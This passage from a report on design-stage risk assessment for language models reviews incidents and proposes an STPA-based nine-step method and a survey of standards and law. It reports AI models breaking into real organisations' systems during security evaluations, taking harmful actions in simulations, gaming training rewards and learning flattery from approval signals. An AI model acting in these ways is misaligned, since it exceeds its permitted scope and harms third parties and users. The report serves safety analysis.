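Other suits make related claims. One, over the death of a user named Joshua, alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and bypassed meaningful safety testing. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the plaintiffs, says the suit joined similar cases in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco in February 2026. Florida filed its own suit in June with its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in an earlier suit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The ruling did not establish that the family's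 account was true.

Self-harm was a known risk in every account of these cases, so how to classify them depends on which account is right. If the Raines are right, OpenAI knew about the danger and judged it badly. If the complaint about rushed testing is accurate, the company knew about the danger and did not test for it adequately. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the design may have been reasonable even though the outcome was terrible.

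### Systems left outside the assessment

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give it photographs of real people, including children, and have it produce sexualised versions. At least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

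Regulators in the UK and the EU asked whether X had assessed this risk beforehand, in effect seeking evidence of design-stage assessment. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, partly to establish whether X had updated its risk assessment "before making any significant changes" to the service, as quoted in Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Two weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar inquiry, which is examining whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them.

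Vergnolle, a scholar who has studied X's published risk reports, thinks the answer is no. X has produced three annual reports under EU law, and none assesses Grok. One discusses child sexual abuse material, calling it a "highly adversarial area", but concludes that X has the risk under control and rates its spread as a "low risk item". On protecting minors, the reports deal mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform.

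X had therefore considered the category, but apparently without the chatbot in mind. A low rating might be defensible for a network that has to catch illegal images uploaded by its users, but it is little guide to the risk when the network's own chatbot will make such images on request. A team that checked what each new feature could produce would have had to reassess the rating. Of the five cases, this one seems to best support the critics' demand for a more systematic search.

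There are two reasons for caution. X's reports to the Commission may not reflect everything that xAI considered internally. And Vergnolle herself argues that Grok lacked guardrails because the company had removed them or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". If she is right, the company chose to go without them, and a longer list of risks might not have changed that choice. She also cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A team that small would struggle to act on a good hazard analysis even if it had one.

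Published frameworks did not help predict any of these incidents. SaferAI ranked xAI second for risk modelling, in an exercise that did not cover image editing.

Neither investigation had produced a finding about Grok at the latest available update. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties on children's risk assessment without deciding whether X had met them. It had also found a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography, and X fixed that fault. The European Commission's case was still pending when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* noted that opening proceedings does not prejudge the result.

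Ofcom, the regulator, had little warning that Grok could undress people in photographs. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared" (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

X announced in January that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Five months later, *Wired* still found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In the ISO/IEC ranking of remedies, a restriction added after launch is a guard, which ranks below inherently safe design.

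Anthropic's incidents happened during safety testing. The company measures its models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which models broke into the systems of real organisations. A wider search later found a fourth.

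Before the incidents, Anthropic knew about both the risk of cyberattacks and the models' behaviour. In its later assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the models' recklessness and their biased reading of evidence that the targets were real. It had described milder forms of both tendencies in documents published with earlier models.

The company had neglected the test environment. Anthropic observed that an exercise containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Neither company had properly checked that the environment was sealed. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening its security, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The company had relied largely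 on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

A hazard analysis of the test environment would probably have caught this. "What happens if the isolation fails?" is an obvious question about any sealed facility, and answering it doesn't require predicting how a new model will behave. The models' conduct was harder to foresee. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. A thorough team might have thought of that combination, but it is much easier to think of in hindsight.

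Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is isolated and the task can be solved. They must also monitor each run in real time and phrase limits as instructions, telling the model that it should not use the internet rather than that it has no access. Anthropic also added simulated versions of the incidents to its pre-release tests. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

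These incidents weaken one claim in Anthropic's August risk report, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. They do not refute the report's conclusion, because the report was about catastrophes and the incidents were not catastrophic. But they are a clear example of harm occurring in a way that the company had not anticipated in its tests.

### Why the cases need careful handling

Once people know that an event happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias affects both those who write post-mortems and those who read them. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, its testers' unease was "hinting at something important", but it did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about every new version, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

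The Model Spec, X's risk reports, Meta's content rules, the 2022 guidelines on self-harm and Anthropic's earlier descriptions of its models were all written before the harm occurred, so they offer some protection against hindsight bias. They are good evidence that a company had thought about a category of risk, but much weaker evidence that a sensible team would have put it near the top of a long list.

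Even companies with all the records can change their minds about what went wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had decided that the models' own reasoning and recklessness were a substantial part of the problem, and it regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. METR has since agreed to investigate independently. A reader who classified the case in July would have had good reason to reclassify it weeks later, and the lawsuits could lead to similar reversals.

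The selection of cases is skewed as well. The public knows about two of them in detail because OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts. A company that doesn't disclose its mistakes will look better in any such collection. Sudden, shocking harms also attract more attention from reporters, lawyers and regulators than slow ones. If a memory feature gradually makes people more dependent on a chatbot, there may be no single incident to report.

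The largest gap is that no one has counted the harms that early analysis prevented. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had begun to game its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments for repair. Anthropic suspects that such work prevented worse incidents, but nobody can know what those models would otherwise have done. Other companies may have had similar successes without reporting them. To estimate how much design-stage assessment reduces harm, a researcher would need to know how many products did and did not go through it, and how often each group caused harm.

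## How a design-stage assessment of a language model would work

Before a model is finished, its developer can ask what a new reward signal might encourage, or who might read the notes a chatbot keeps. Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries already have methods for answering such questions. A developer could combine these methods into a nine-step assessment, with each step producing a document that someone outside the team can check.

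This section uses an imaginary general chat assistant with 100 million weekly users as its example, and all figures are illustrative. The assistant's developer is considering two changes for the next version, neither of which has been built. One is long-term memory, which would carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next. The other is training on user approval, which would reward the model for replies that get a thumbs-up.

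| Step | Document |
|---|---|
| 1. Define purpose, users and foreseeable misuse | Scope statement, with a limit on acceptable risk |
| 2. List the losses | Ranked list of losses |
| 3. Go through the risk categories | Risk register, with a reason for each exclusion |
| 4. Find hazards and their causes | Hazard analysis |
| 5. Estimate likelihood and severity | Risk model, with ranges |
| 6. Choose design changes | Record of options and reasons |
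| 7. Set tests and stop conditions | Test plan |
| 8. Name who decides | Signed decision |
| 9. Fix when to repeat the work | Review date and list of triggers |

The steps overlap in practice. If the team finds a hazard in the fourth step, it may go back to the third to add a category. The team can plan all nine steps before the main training run, although most of the tests come later.

### Purpose, users and losses

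The scope statement starts with the assistant's purpose, such as helping adults with writing, questions and everyday problems. Predicting who else will use it, and how, is harder. Methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, because what a model can do depends on prompts, tools and the products around it. The team can still list the obvious cases. Teenagers will say they are adults, people in crisis will turn to the assistant at night, and a jealous person will open their partner's account and ask what the assistant remembers.

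Some of the people affected will never use the product. For example, a user who complains about her sister gives the assistant information about someone who has not consented. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Berkeley guide for developers, recommends considering effects on groups and society as well as individuals.

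The team also has to decide where the system ends. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises including the parts over which the designers have some control. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, can control whether the plant releases radioactive material but not the wind. Similarly, the assistant's developer cannot prevent a user's breakdown, but it controls the reward signal, the memory store, the filters and the staff who read complaints. The boundary is harder to draw if other companies build companion apps on the same model, and there is no standard way to list such dependencies.

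The scope statement should set a limit on acceptable risk before anyone estimates the risk. A team that sets the limit afterwards will be tempted to put it just above the estimated risk of its preferred design. Ziosi and colleagues cite limits from two older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

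Suppose the assistant's developer sets a limit of 2,000 harmful replies a week to people in crisis. A developer that launches without a limit also accepts some number of harmful replies, without knowing how many, although writing down any such number looks callous. Safety engineers commonly add a duty to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", so a developer that meets its limit should still make any further improvement that costs little.

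Many AI companies instead compare a new model with an existing one, such as their own last release. Because the baseline changes with each release, small increases in harm can add up. If a company tolerates a 10% rise in the rate of harmful replies each time, the rate can more than double after eight releases, even though every one of them passed.

The second step is to list the losses. A loss is anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, so a leaked secret can count as well as an injury. Leveson and Thomas suggest identifying those people, asking what they value, and turning each answer into a loss. The assistant's list might read:

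- L1: A user dies or suffers serious injury.
- L2: Private information reaches someone who should not have it.
- L3: A user makes a damaging decision about health, money or a relationship.
- L4: A user comes to depend on the assistant and withdraws from other people.
- L5: Someone uses the assistant to hurt others.

The list of losses should leave out component failures such as "the crisis filter fails". Naming a component this early would steer the team towards it and away from other causes of the same loss. Managers should also rank the losses, because the ranking will determine where the team puts its effort if time runs short.

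### Going through the risk categories

For the third step, the team needs a list of risk categories that somebody else wrote, so that it doesn't consider only the risks it usually thinks of. It can use one of several public catalogues of AI risks or the shorter list in Barrett and colleagues' guide, which includes discrimination, damage to democratic processes, help with weapons, manipulation of users and loss of control over the system. For each category, the team records in the risk register either the risks it found or its reason for leaving the category out.

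Writing down the reason for excluding a category helps the developer notice when that reason is inadequate. Weapons, for example, stay in the assessment even though neither memory nor an approval reward teaches the model any chemistry. With memory, someone could spread a dangerous request over weeks of harmless-looking conversations, and a filter that reads one conversation at a time would miss it. Environmental damage is easier to exclude, provided an engineer confirms that storing the notes takes very little energy.

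The lack of a test is a bad reason to leave a risk out of the assessment. Barrett and colleagues want developers to track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet, whereas OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable.

Catalogues take a long time to compile, and a team that has checked every item in one may think it has found every risk. Databases of past AI incidents help fill gaps, but they overrepresent cases that attracted attention and contain nothing about features that nobody has launched.

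A long list can also be too general to use. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, describe work for the US Department of Defense on LLMs that look up documents before they answer. They found that starting from a "blank page" was difficult and slow even for experts, while long lists of hazards overwhelmed the people who had to set priorities. Their solution was six reusable scenarios:

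- A malicious user gets the system to produce malicious content.
- A user puts the system to an unauthorised use.
- The system produces unacceptable content in response to an innocent request.
- Poor output goes undetected.
- A user cannot correct poor output.
- A user relies on the system too much or too little.

The last two fit the memory feature well. For example, if the assistant wrongly records that a user has diabetes, can the user find the note and delete it? Charnetzki and Pomales attach questions like this to each scenario. AI specialists then rate how likely the problem is, and users rate how much it would matter. In their fictional business example, undetected poor output was rated high on both. The ranking would probably differ for a public chat assistant, because many of its users have no colleague to check the answer.

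### Finding hazards and causes with STPA

According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a study of AI tools for hazard analysis, most accidents in complex software systems begin when parts that each work as designed interact badly. STPA, a method for finding such interactions, treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. A thermostat is a simple controller that turns the heating on and off and senses the room's temperature. In an AI company, the controller can be a program, a model, a team or a manager.

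The first of STPA's four stages defines the purpose of the analysis. The team has already listed its losses, so it now adds the hazards that could lead to them:

- H1: The assistant endorses a belief or plan that endangers someone (L1, L3, L5).
- H2: The assistant reveals personal information to someone other than the user (L2).
- H3: The assistant acts on false or outdated information about the user (L1, L3).
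- H4: The assistant discourages the user from turning to other people (L1, L4).

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. For example, "The assistant gives an unsafe reply" does not specify which replies the team should prevent.

In the second stage, the team draws the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. Product managers, near the top, choose the training team's goals. The training team sets the rewards that shape the model. A memory system selects which notes to store and which to give the model during a conversation. Users send feedback up through ratings and complaints.

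Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before any further analysis. Here, the training team receives ratings, which show whether a user liked a reply, but no information about what the user did next. The team believes that people approve of replies that help them. STPA calls this kind of belief, about the thing being controlled, a "process model". No feedback in the diagram would correct the team's belief if it were wrong.

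The diagram can be rough. An analysis needs only one controller, one command and one controlled process, so it can start long before engineers have settled the architecture. Leveson and Thomas think that is the most efficient time to do it.

In the third stage, the team looks for unsafe control actions. For each command, or "control action", the team asks whether it could cause a hazard if the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or, for actions that have a duration, gives it for too long or too short a period.

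| | Memory system gives the model a note about the user | Training rewards replies that users approved |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A user who discussed suicide last week asks about tablet doses, and the model answers without the note. | Users dislike replies that urge them to get help, so these earn no reward and the model stops giving them. |
| Given wrongly | A partner is using the account, and the reply mentions the user's health. | A user approves of a reply that endorsed giving up medication, and training rewards it. |
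| Wrong time | The note arrives after the model has answered. | The reward follows the rating, before anyone knows whether the advice did harm. |
| Too long or too short | The note drops out halfway through a long conversation, or stays for months after the user has recovered. | Training continues until the approval signal outweighs the signals that discouraged flattery. |

The final entry resembles what OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

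The team must specify the context that makes each control action unsafe, because the same action can be harmless in another context. For example, rewarding a reply that a user liked is harmless when the reply was a recipe. The team also links each unsafe control action to a hazard, so that a reader can trace it back to a loss.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep the entry even if the crisis filter would catch a bad reply before the user saw it. The filter may fail, and nobody would deliberately train a model to depend on it.

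In the fourth stage, the team explains how each unsafe control action could occur. STPA calls these explanations loss scenarios. The team also looks for cases in which a controller gives the right command but the process does not carry it out. For instance, when a user deletes a note, the system might remove the note but keep a summary based on it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop is operating properly. In one such scenario for the assistant, two changes have an effect together that neither would have alone. The memory system correctly records that a user dislikes being contradicted, and the model, which has correctly learned to win approval, uses the note to agree with him more.

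Other structured methods might find the same scenario, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA can. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. A fishbone analysis starts from an accident and works back through its possible causes, but it is poorly suited to causes that reinforce each other, as the memory and the reward do here.

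FMEA is better suited to the parts of the assistant that can break. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* outlines the usual steps. A team from several disciplines draws a flowchart of the process, lists how each part could fail, and notes the causes and effects. In the memory feature, the database could return another user's notes, or a deletion job could stop halfway. An engineer knows what these parts should do and can therefore describe how they might fail. FMEA is a poor fit for the approval reward, which could work as intended and still produce a dangerous model.

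FMEA also has a well-known flaw in how it ranks failures. Teams traditionally score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number" and start with the highest. Suppose the assistant's crisis detector sometimes misses a user in danger, which the team scores 9, 4 and 7. The memory system also sometimes confuses two of a user's friends, leading to bad advice about the wrong one, which the team scores 6, 7 and 6. Both failures get 252, though only the first is likely to kill someone. If engineers then make the first slightly easier to detect, lowering the 7 to a 6, its number falls to 216 and the memory failure ranks above it.

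Multiplying the scores produces a number with no fixed meaning, because a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, as Quality Digest explains. Another Quality Digest article gives a car-making example in which a hazardous fault ranks the same as a cosmetic one. In 2019 American and German car industry bodies dropped the risk priority number from their joint handbook, according to BioProcess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*. They replaced it with a table that assigns one of three priorities to each combination of scores. The assistant's developer could use a similar table or sort failures by severity first.

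### Estimating likelihood and severity

The hazard analysis shows how the assistant could hurt people but not how many it would hurt. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, lists this among STPA's limitations. It adds that numerical estimates are often too unreliable to be useful in complex systems of people and machines. Mylius also thinks expert judgement may suit frontier AI better than numerical estimates, because data are sparse. But a developer choosing between two designs still needs some idea of which is worse and by how much.

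A probabilistic risk model breaks the path to a harm into steps and assigns a probability to each. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's 100 million weekly users is in crisis and brings it up, which makes 100,000 cases a week. In the first design, which trains on user approval, the model gives a harmful reply in 5% of these cases, or 5,000 a week. In the second design, which uses trained reviewers' judgments instead, the rate is 1%, or 1,000 a week.

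The estimated share of users in crisis could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The totals would be 50,000 and 10,000 if the share is 1 in 100, and 500 and 100 if it is 1 in 10,000. In both cases the reviewer design's total is one-fifth of the other design's, so the team can rank the two without knowing the share. It does need to know the share to determine whether either design meets the limit of 2,000.

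The 5% and the 1% matter more for the ranking, and they are harder to estimate because neither design exists. The team could make small versions of both by training its current model a little further, then have clinicians judge the replies. The full versions might still behave differently. If the plausible ranges are 2% to 10% for the approval design and 0.5% to 4% for the reviewer design, the weekly totals run from 2,000 to 10,000 and from 500 to 4,000. These ranges overlap, so reporting only 5,000 and 1,000 would overstate what the team knows.

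Ordinary test results cannot replace a risk model. A test can show that the assistant sometimes endorses a dangerous plan, but the risk also depends on how many people will ask it about such plans. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance so far on how developers should use test results in risk models.

Severity should be estimated separately, and averages can mislead. Suppose the model has 100 million users, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that exposes all of their notes. The fault would affect an average of 100,000 users a year, but in almost every year it would affect nobody, and if it did occur it would affect all 100 million. Whoever approves the memory feature should see the worst case as well as the average.

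### Changing the design

The team rewrites each hazard as a requirement to prevent it. For example, "The assistant reveals personal information to someone other than the user" becomes "The assistant must not reveal personal information to anyone other than the user". A second kind of requirement covers what should happen if the hazard occurs anyway, such as detecting the disclosure and stopping it. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into either kind, because a better one may turn up later.

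The team then looks for solutions, first in safer design, then in guards, and finally in warnings. The safest design leaves out the approval reward. The developer could also restrict the reward to subjects such as recipes and computer code, or give more weight to the trained reviewers. A guard could be a filter that catches flattery after the model has written it, and a warning could be a notice that the assistant may be too agreeable, though few people in crisis will read it.

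Memory is more difficult because reducing one hazard increases another. If the system stores nothing about a user's mental health, a jealous partner cannot find it, but the model will answer the question about tablet doses without access to what the user said last week. The developer might compromise on a warning flag that the model can use but never mention, and that expires after a month. The flag creates new hazards because it could be wrong and the user could not see or correct it. The team therefore has to analyse the revised design as well.

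Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers record the options they considered and the reasons for their choice. For the memory feature, the record would show that the team knew it was trading some privacy for some safety.

Cost-benefit analysis is a weak guide to such choices because it deals poorly with harms that have no price. Ziosi and colleagues describe an alternative from climate planning called robust decision-making, in which planners check each option against many possible futures. It is largely untested for frontier AI, but a simple version is easy to apply. The reviewer design stays within the limit of 2,000 if the share of users in crisis rises by half, and reaches it if the share doubles. The approval design exceeds the limit even if the share does not rise.

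### Tests, stop conditions and the person who decides

Every hazard in the register needs a test or, if no test exists, a plan for monitoring it. Charnetzki and Pomales match tests to each of their six scenarios, with several versions for testers with different levels of access to the system. Red teams can attack the safeguards of a complete product. Tests of whether people rely on it too much need to involve users, and for an assistant with a memory they would probably have to last for weeks. Thumbs-up ratings would be a poor test for flattery, as they were for GPT-4o.

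A stop condition is a result, fixed in advance, that halts the work. Suppose clinicians judge the new model's replies in 300 crisis conversations. A model with a harmful reply rate of 1% would give about three harmful replies, and a model with a rate of 5% would give about 15. If the team agrees to stop at eight or more, a 1% model has less than a 2% chance of being halted, and a 5% model has less than a 2% chance of passing. A 3% model would pass about a third of the time, even though it would give 3,000 harmful replies a week, well over the limit. The team needs more conversations to rule out a 3% model, and it will have time to write them if it works this out during design.

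The developer should specify in the test plan what will be stopped if each condition is met. Barrett and colleagues want developers to update their risk assessment before each "go/no-go" decision on a major stage or investment. If the small-scale trial confirms that the approval reward leads to harmful replies in 5% of cases, the developer drops the reward before paying for the full training. If the finished model fails the 300-conversation test, it goes back to post-training. If too many users report that the assistant has exposed their notes, engineers switch the memory off, which is possible only if the developer has built in a way to do so.

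Someone has to enforce these conditions as the launch date approaches. Leveson and Thomas say that technical decisions about safety should be independent of cost and schedule, and that an organisation needs an explicit procedure for settling conflicts between them. The assistant's developer could give the decision to a head of safety who does not report to anyone with a growth target. If the chief executive can overrule that person, the signed decision should record when this happened and why.

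The same document should state the residual risk in plain figures, because people will find it much harder to sign off on "about 1,000 harmful replies a week to people in crisis" than on "low" residual risk.

### When to repeat the assessment

Leveson and Thomas call for a hazard analysis of every proposed change. An LLM developer makes too many small changes to repeat all nine steps each time, so it needs to decide in advance which changes should reopen the assessment. A new reward signal or a new kind of stored information should reopen it, as should an incident of a kind not listed in the register.

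The risk model also shows when changes in use should trigger a review. The reviewer design reaches the limit of 2,000 if the share of users in crisis doubles to 1 in 500, or if the assistant grows to 200 million users. Neither requires a change to the model, so a developer that reviews only its own changes would miss both. A fixed review date helps catch changes that the other triggers miss.

Repeating the analysis should take less effort than doing it the first time. The hazard analysis lists each unsafe control action with its controller and the hazards it could cause, so an engineer who wants the memory system to store photographs can look up the entries for that system and revise them. Mylius considers this traceability an advantage over informal methods, even for a company whose experts would have found the same hazards without STPA.

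### Staffing, cost and the paperwork objection

Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team with different kinds of expertise, led by a facilitator who knows the method. For the assistant, the team might include engineers who work on rewards and memory, a clinician, a privacy lawyer and someone who reads user complaints. The designers know the system best but can become defensive and argue that they have already dealt with a problem. Testers often make good members because finding faults is their job. The work should be part of the design effort, since a separate group would tend to deliver its findings after the designers had moved on.

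The best figures on how long an assessment takes come from a factory, where an eight-person team used STPA to analyse a new automated manufacturing process in three weeks. Seven of the eight had never heard of STPA before. The team met as a group only twice, for less than three hours each time, and the facilitator did the rest through separate interviews. The analysis took about 300 person-hours, or less than two months' work for one person. Assessing an LLM would probably take longer, because AI developers, unlike manufacturing engineers, often cannot say what their system will do.

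The *STPA Handbook* also relays reports that STPA takes a hundredth or even a thousandth as long as older methods. Leveson and Thomas, who helped to develop STPA, admit that they have little carefully collected data on this, and a claim that large needs better evidence. They also say, more believably, that teams spend most of the time learning how their own system works, which any method would require.

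Doing STPA well also takes training. *STPA Adoption in a Large Defence Organisation* (2026) describes a steep learning curve and warns that "one poor application poisons the well". The organisation trains people as supervised practitioners, who can contribute to an analysis but not run one alone. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a stricter procedure for the fourth stage. It is more repeatable and frequently reveals previously unknown flaws, but its added rules make it slower to teach.

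Mylius proposes that an AI company begin with a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat. People who already work in system safety would need a few weeks of training first. The analysts would interview the staff who know the system, then compare their findings with the hazards the company had already identified. The company would track the hours spent and decide whether the new findings were worth the time. Google's pilot of STPA for the reliability of its services was about this size, with two engineers working part-time for five months.

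Critics say such methods turn into paperwork that slows developers down and buries serious risks under trivial ones. The nine documents lend this criticism some support. Mylius replies that a team can start with the worst losses. It still draws the whole control structure, but then looks only for control actions that could lead to the chosen loss. The assistant's developer could begin with L1, the death or serious injury of a user, and ignore anything that merely annoys people. This saves no time in the second stage but a lot in the third and fourth.

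The reply is a good one, but a developer that starts with L1 may not get to L4, because companies' published frameworks already concentrate on the worst losses. The developer should therefore set a date for reaching L4.

Mylius also wants the analysis to stay "action-focused", a lesson from the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan. An easy check is whether the analysis has changed the data, the rewards or the features. If it hasn't after months of work, either the first design was unusually good or nobody used the analysis.

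Developers will be tempted to have an LLM write the documents. STPA makes this more practical because it divides the work into small tasks with traceable results, but an LLM can then produce an analysis faster than anyone can read it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to tools of this kind and identifies several hazards, including someone steering the analysis by tampering with the system description, and the tool emailing its report before validation errors are resolved.

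## When and how standards and laws require risks to be assessed

A developer that followed all nine steps would do more than any current standard or law requires. Voluntary standards recommend starting risk assessment before design begins, but most laws that carry penalties require an assessment only by launch. A developer could therefore comply with many of these laws by finishing its assessment the week before launch, long after choosing the training data and rewards.

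### Standards that start early

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Of its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), "map" has the most to do with design, and a team can complete it without a finished model. The team records the system's purpose, the setting in which people will use it, the laws that apply and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. It then uses incident reports and experience with similar systems to estimate how likely and how large the effects on individuals, groups and society will be. By the end, the team should know enough to decide whether to design the system.

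NIST leaves the choice of method to the team, but its 2024 profile for generative AI lists 12 risks, from help with weapons to loss of privacy. One of them, "human-AI configuration", includes relying too much on a chatbot or becoming emotionally entangled with it. A company that worked through this list would have to consider some of the everyday harms that frontier safety frameworks leave out. The Berkeley guide by Barrett and colleagues, which supplements NIST's framework for general-purpose models, ties the assessment to go/no-go decisions.

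The international standards are looser about timing. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, describes a cycle much like Ziosi and colleagues' five stages. It is meant for any organisation, so it does not specify when an AI project should begin the cycle. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, adapts the cycle to AI and relates it to the stages of a system's life. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, covers assessments of how an AI system affects people and society, including when to do them. All three offer guidance rather than requirements, so a company cannot fail to comply with them. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of the rule that safe design comes before guards and warnings, is addressed to committees that write safety standards, so it would affect a chatbot only through one of their standards.

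*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) makes the most direct case for early work, arguing that developers can and should do as much risk management as possible before the final training run because this reduces the burden later. Work done during planning delays release much less than assessment done once the model exists, when every week of assessment postpones release and assessors come under pressure to finish.

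Their proposal depends on pairing a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model is, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. The developer decides in advance how well the safeguards must work at each level of danger. The imaginary chat assistant has a limit of 2,000 harmful replies a week across 100,000 conversations with people in crisis. If the finished model gives harmful replies in 3% of these conversations, a filter must catch at least a third of those replies. At 5%, it must catch at least 60%. The developer can work out these requirements before training, and afterwards has to measure only the model and the filter.

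The arithmetic is easy once somebody has listed the harm and found an indicator that tracks it. To find unlisted risks, Campos and colleagues rely partly on open-ended red-teaming. This can't be done on a model until it exists, although testers can start on its predecessor. The framework is a proposal with no legal force. Its main influence so far may be through the grades given by SaferAI, which Campos founded.

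### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making design-stage assessment a legal duty. It requires a documented risk management system covering an AI system's whole life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, before using other controls and information for users. Tests must use metrics and thresholds the provider defined beforehand.

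Article 9 applies only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit. A general chat assistant is not among these examples, but a hiring tool built on the same model could be high-risk.

Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk rules, so there is no record yet of Article 9 working. The rules will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026) argues in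 *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments merely bought time.

General-purpose models have their own rules, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced capabilities and large enough to affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from their development, release or use. The article does not say when the assessment must begin.

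### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail missing from Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes. Meta, whose framework describes the most design-stage work, declined to sign in July 2025.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a structured search for risks. Under Measure 2.1, the company lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then determines which are systemic. Every company must include four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for how each identified risk could come about.

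Measure 3.2 requires tests of the model, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. SaferAI found that no company had committed to such open-ended testing in its framework. Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling by "at least state-of-the-art" methods but does not name any. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

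Emotional harm may not count as a systemic risk under the Code. When companies list possible risks, they must draw on the Code's examples, which include public mental health and privacy. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can flatter a lonely user, so a company could list this risk and then drop it. The company must describe its identification process to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the Code does not expressly require a reason for each exclusion.

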